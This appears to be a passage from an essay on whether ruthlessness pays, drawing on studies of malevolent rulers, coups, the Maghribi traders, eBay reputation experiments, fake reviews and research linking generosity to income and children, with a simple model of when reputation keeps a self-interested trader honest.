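Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 are malevolent. Half of them seek power, as do 450 of the other 9,900. If one in 50 seekers in each group succeeds, one malevolent person and nine others become rulers. Malevolent people then make up 1% of the population but 10% of the rulers, even though they are no more likely to succeed than others who seek power.

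The direct evidence for overrepresentation is also limited. Althaus and Baumann cite, among other studies, the survey by Boddy and colleagues and the research by Babiak and colleagues, who found no link between psychopathy and rank in the companies they studied. They also cite a study of American presidents, but it concerns fearless dominance, which has more to do with boldness than with a lack of scruples. Althaus and Baumann point out that historians and journalists may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also accept that power can corrupt, so some rulers may have become malevolent only after gaining it.

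Sadism complicates the question further, because a sadist wants other people to suffer and may take risks to make that happen, while a ruthless agent is indifferent to their suffering. Althaus and Baumann describe Hitler repeatedly watching a film of the deaths of men who had tried to kill him in 1944. Watching it did nothing to help him win the war or stay in power. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, because their self-control lets them hide what they are.

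We can't tell from the list of famous tyrants how often ruthless people succeed, because most of those who failed have been forgotten. Oliverotto is remembered only because Machiavelli wrote about him. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) included failed coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. A plotter therefore had about an even chance of taking power, and failure often meant prison, exile or death. Not all plotters are ruthless, though. The count also leaves out conspiracies that the authorities discovered before anyone acted, so the real chance of success was probably lower.

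The heads of Stalin's secret police are a small sample selected by the office they held, regardless of whether they succeeded. Genrikh Yagoda, Nikolai Yezhov and Beria ran it in turn from 1934 to 1945, and each organised mass arrests and executions. All three had the ruthlessness that people credit for Stalin's success, and they also had spies, prisons and armed men. Stalin had Yagoda shot in 1938 and Yezhov in 1940, and Stalin's successors had Beria shot nine months after Stalin died.

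## Reputation among traders, online sellers and employees

A merchant cannot force anyone to trade with him. If he cheats one person, others may refuse to deal with him, so even a merchant with no scruples may earn more by being honest. Tit-for-tat relies on the victim to retaliate, but when news of cheating spreads, people the cheat has never met can punish him too.

### When honesty earns more

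Suppose a trader can gain an extra amount G by cheating in today's deal, but will then lose a profit of m on every later deal. Let d be the weight he gives the next deal compared with the present one. It is less than 1 if he is impatient or if there may not be a next deal. He gives the deal after that a weight of d², and so on, so cheating costs him

md + md² + md³ + … = md/(1 − d).

A purely self-interested trader does at least as well by staying honest if this cost is at least as large as G.

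If G is 100 and m is 10, d/(1 − d) must be at least 10, so d must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If only half of his future partners hear about the cheating, he loses an average of 5 per deal instead of 10, and d must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. For a perfectly patient trader, d is the chance of another deal, so the condition can also be stated as the number of later deals he must expect.

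| Share of future partners who hear of the cheating | Lowest d at which honesty pays | Later deals a patient trader must expect |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.91 | 10 |
| **Half** | 0.95 | 20 |
| **A quarter** | 0.98 | 40 |
| **One in ten** | 0.99 | 100 |

Slow news also helps a cheat, because he can keep cheating until it arrives. If everyone hears about the first deception, but only after five more deals, he can cheat six times before he loses his business. Honesty then pays only if d is at least 0.984, which means about 62 later deals.

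The same formula gives the most that anyone can safely entrust to a ruthless trader. If m is 10 and d is 0.95, his future business is worth $190 to him, so he will hand over $150 that belongs to a partner but keep $250. Partners who understand this will offer him only small deals, while someone whose conscience would stop them from keeping the $250 could get larger deals. But partners would have to know that the person has such a conscience, and a record of honesty in small deals can't prove it, because a ruthless trader would have been honest in those too.

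### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants, originally from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, who in the eleventh century traded from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could send goods to another Maghribi in Palermo to sell for him instead of making the voyage himself. But the agent in Palermo could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Historians know how the traders dealt with this problem mainly from papers that a synagogue in Fustat kept in a storeroom because they might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about the traders, most of them letters.

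The economist Avner Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders relied on a coalition in which news about agents' conduct circulated. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, quote his definition of the coalition, in which members employed only other members as agents and never employed anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat traded on his own account, agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

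One of Greif's examples is Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Greif says that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Abun complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, he cleared his name but still struggled to find partners. If rumours can ruin honest traders too, those traders have less future business to protect and so gain less from being honest.

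In another case, Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo sold a partner's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with his partner, although the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with him. Greif takes this as a sign that Khalluf cared about his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end the partnership without complications. He may simply have thought it fair, and we can't tell from the letters which motive mattered.

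Greif argues that a merchant in Sicily had reason to refuse to hire an agent who had cheated somebody else, because an agent with a bad name has less to lose by cheating again. Suppose that an agent gives the next deal a weight of 0.95 relative to the current one and could gain 100 by cheating. After each deal, there is a 10% chance that he and his merchant will part for some unrelated reason. An agent with a good name can then find another merchant, so a profit of about 5 per deal is enough to keep him honest. Since a known cheat can't find another merchant, the weight he gives the next deal falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and he needs a profit of about 17. A merchant who expects others to shun the cheat therefore saves money by shunning him too, even if he feels no sympathy for the victim.

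Refusing to hire a known cheat works only while merchants expect one another to refuse. If they expect others to go on hiring him, he has as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else and is just as safe to employ. A merchant may also keep a known cheat if replacing him would cost more than the extra pay needed to keep him honest.

### The dispute over the courts

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They point out that the Maghribis could take a dispute to a Jewish court and then to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Traders often backed up their informal cooperation with formal partnerships, which set out each partner's investment and share of the profits. Edwards and Ogilvie also stress that punishment by a whole group is much more demanding than punishment by the victim alone, because it requires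 news to travel quickly and accurately. The published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements, but holds that this web was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replies that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that the question is how far they could deter a distant agent from cheating. By his count, the scholarship that Edwards and Ogilvie cite describes only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also disputes their claim that Abun's accusers had gone to a court of law, because the word in Abun's letter, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

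Around 1040, Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused his agent in Tunisia, Yahya ben Musa, of keeping the money from a sale. Ya'qub appealed to a court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. People in Tunisia became hostile to Yahya and withheld money they owed to his family. Yahya wrote that his only wish was to clear his name.

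Greif concludes that Yahya was afraid of damage to his reputation, not of the court. But Ya'qub made his threat in an appeal to a court, and people turned on Yahya after a power of attorney arrived, so legal documents seem to have helped spread the accusation. Greif also notes that courts made cheating public.

The small number of lawsuits doesn't settle whether reputation or the courts kept agents honest. If everyone feared the courts, few cases would reach them, and a synagogue storeroom is unlikely to contain the records of Muslim judges. Either way, a Maghribi agent with no scruples had reasons to be honest. But the more those reasons came from courts and soldiers, the less the Maghribi example shows about whether reputation alone can keep ruthless people honest.

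### What a good record was worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay usually know nothing about a seller except what earlier customers have reported. Buyer and seller can rate each other after each sale. In the early 2000s, each listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of users who had given the seller positive ratings minus the number who had given negative ones.

Sellers with high scores tend to get better prices, but they may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods. To separate these effects, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with real auctions, reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). One of them, John Swanson, a dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He randomly assigned one lot of each pair to his usual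 name and the other to one of seven new names with no record, and gave every buyer the same service.

The researchers dropped two pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the remaining 198, Swanson sold 124 lots under his own name and 111 under the new ones. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the premium could be much larger or close to nothing. Some of the premium may also have come from old customers rather than the public score. People who had previously rated Swanson made up 24% of the bidders on the lots under his own name, counting each person once per lot, but only 11% on the others.

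A premium of $1.20 per sale can still deter a frequent seller from cheating. If a seller takes $15 for a lot, sends nothing and then has to start again under a new name, the lost premium cancels out the gain after about 13 sales, and Swanson listed dozens of lots a week. But this calculation assumes that one theft ruins the seller's reputation, and one more complaint would barely have changed Swanson's score, which was above 2,000.

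Complaints did not hurt new sellers either. The researchers bought lots from three of them and left one or two negative ratings, saying that an item was not as described or was in poor condition. In 35 new pairs, the sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. Buyers were willing to pay more to the seller with complaints in 11 cases and to the seller without in 9.

With 35 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate penalty. The complaints may also have looked suspicious, because they came from accounts with no record. Resnick and colleagues think that most buyers looked at the score without clicking through to the details.

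Those buyers ignored useful information. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating for 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score, and Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which complaints affected prices only after that change. How much a dishonest seller loses can therefore depend on how a website displays its ratings.

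Sellers can also buy a good record. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, typically by refunding people who bought the product and gave it five stars. The products' average ratings rose briefly, and the researchers found that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests the sellers were mostly promoting poor products.

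Fake reviews make the condition for honesty harder to meet because they reduce m. A cheat who can replace a lost reputation for the price of some refunds has little reason to protect it. Fake reviews also make honest reviews less informative, so honest sellers gain less from earning them.

### Generosity, income and children

Nobody publishes ratings of employees, but colleagues and former bosses remember how people behaved and pass this on when a job comes up. If selfish behaviour damages people's reputations, selfish people should do worse over the years. In *Generosity pays*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing how much selfish and generous people earned and how many children they had.

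The researchers used four large surveys from Europe and the United States. Some measured generosity by people's attitudes to helping others, and some by what people had done. In a British survey, for example, the researchers looked at how much people gave to charity and how much time they spent volunteering in 2010. Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* reports that by 2016, income and number of children had both increased more among the more generous people.

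In an American survey that followed people for 14 years, the most generous quarter had the highest incomes and the most children. But in the two surveys that questioned people only once, one American and one European, moderately generous people tended to earn the most. The researchers suggest that very generous people may choose badly paid jobs that let them help others. If so, they earned less but got the work they wanted.

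In a separate survey, Strimling and colleagues found that people generally expected selfish people to earn more. They suggest that this belief may be one reason people go on being selfish when it doesn't benefit them.

A Dutch study confirmed only part of the result. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, surveyed 2,367 people from a representative panel and preregistered their predictions. They measured selfishness with a short questionnaire from the earlier research and six choices about dividing money between oneself and another person. They also measured greed, the feeling of never having enough. The table gives the correlations.

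| | Selfish attitudes | Selfish choices about money | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal income** | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| **Household income** | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| **Number of children** | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| **Satisfaction with life** | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

People with selfish attitudes had fewer children, as in the earlier research, but did not earn less. People who made selfish choices lived in poorer households but had as many children as others. All these links are weak. At a correlation of −0.08, about 46% of selfish people and 54% of unselfish people would be in the half of the population with more children. Allowing for age and gender weakened the link between selfish attitudes and number of children to −0.04, and strengthened the link between selfish choices and lower personal income from −0.04 to −0.09.

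Greedy people lived in slightly richer households but were less satisfied with their lives, after the researchers allowed for age and gender. They also had fewer children, probably in part because they were younger on average. Greed is not the same as ruthlessness, but someone who always wants more may never feel that they have reached their goal.

The results on children are less consistent than those on income. *The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success* reports that men with a helpful attitude towards others had more children, but women with that attitude had fewer. Selfish people may also want fewer children, since children take time and money, in which case having fewer would not mean they had failed to reach their goals.

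### Whether generosity raises income

Higher income could make people more generous, rather than the reverse, because people with more money can afford to give more away. Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, analysed surveys of 80,337 people in 76 countries. People with higher household incomes were more likely to have donated money, volunteered and helped a stranger. The link was strongest for donations, as one would expect if wealth makes giving easier. The same increase in income was associated with 56% higher odds of donating, 27% higher odds of helping a stranger and 16% higher odds of volunteering.

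The surveys that followed people over time are better evidence, because a pay rise in 2016 can't have caused a donation in 2010. But they don't rule out other explanations. A junior doctor may give to charity because she expects to earn much more in a few years. Education, good health or a stable family could also make people both more generous and more successful.

Even if generosity does raise income, reputation may not be the reason. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *It pays to be generous* describes the researchers' idea that generous people build stronger social networks, which help them find jobs. Hoyer and colleagues also report the team's suggestions that groups give generous people more status and that many well-paid jobs require working well with others. Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn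 less money* that their data could not test the explanation based on social relationships.

These findings can also fit the higher pay of disagreeable men, since someone may bargain hard with an employer and still volunteer at weekends. Selfish people, like disagreeable people, are not necessarily ruthless. A person who gives nothing to charity may never have lied to a colleague, and a ruthless person may donate generously when the boss can see it.

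The type of job may matter as well. Hoyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which greed was associated with lower income among people over 35 but was unrelated to income among younger people. Greedy sales managers, however, earned about 10% more than people with middle incomes. Perhaps a bad reputation takes years to reduce people's income and matters less in sales, where many customers buy only once. But the study of greed was not designed to test this.

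### When reputation fails

Reputation gives a ruthless agent a reason to be honest only when cheating would hurt its later dealings, and in several common situations it would not. For example, a shopkeeper with no scruples can charge regular customers a fair price and overcharge tourists, who are unlikely to return.

When dealings are anonymous, nobody can tell who cheated, so cheating loses no future business and even a perfectly patient agent gains by it. The one-shot games in Greek prisons were anonymous in this way. The problem partly remains when victims can complain but others can't tell whom they are complaining about.

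Moving away has much the same effect if a bad reputation doesn't follow. A Maghribi agent would have found this difficult because traders in Egypt, Tunisia and Sicily wrote to one another, but an eBay seller could just register again. Resnick and colleagues explain that buyers have to treat all new sellers, including honest ones, with some suspicion, because otherwise cheats could start again without penalty. The new sellers in the experiment had up to 17 positive ratings by the end, but these made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay.

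Reputation also doesn't protect against someone who is about to leave the market. Suppose an established eBay seller plans to retire, sells 500 lots at $15 each and sends none of them. He takes $7,500, as much as he would earn from the $1.20 premium on 6,250 honest sales. His excellent record makes the fraud easier because buyers trust it. Only the law can deter him then, so courts may be necessary even where reputation normally works well.

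A partner can reduce this danger by limiting the stakes. But people tend to entrust more money to someone who has never let them down, so a patient, ruthless agent can wait to cheat until the amount is worth more than all the business he expects to do afterwards.

Finally, reputation depends on victims knowing about the fraud and being able to tell others. The merchant in Fustat could not complain about a false price if he never learned the true one. Suppose a cheat who is caught loses 10 on each later deal. If victims discover only one fraud in 20, his expected loss is only 0.50 per deal. If cheating gains him 100, honesty pays better only if he expects more than 200 later deals.

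Other victims know but are afraid to speak, or have promised not to. Kantor and Twohey (2017) reported in *Harvey Weinstein Paid Off Sexual Harassment Accusers for Decades* that the film producer had reached at least eight settlements with women over nearly three decades. Confidentiality clauses kept the women from warning others. Weinstein remained one of the most powerful people in Hollywood until the article appeared, and his company dismissed him three days later.
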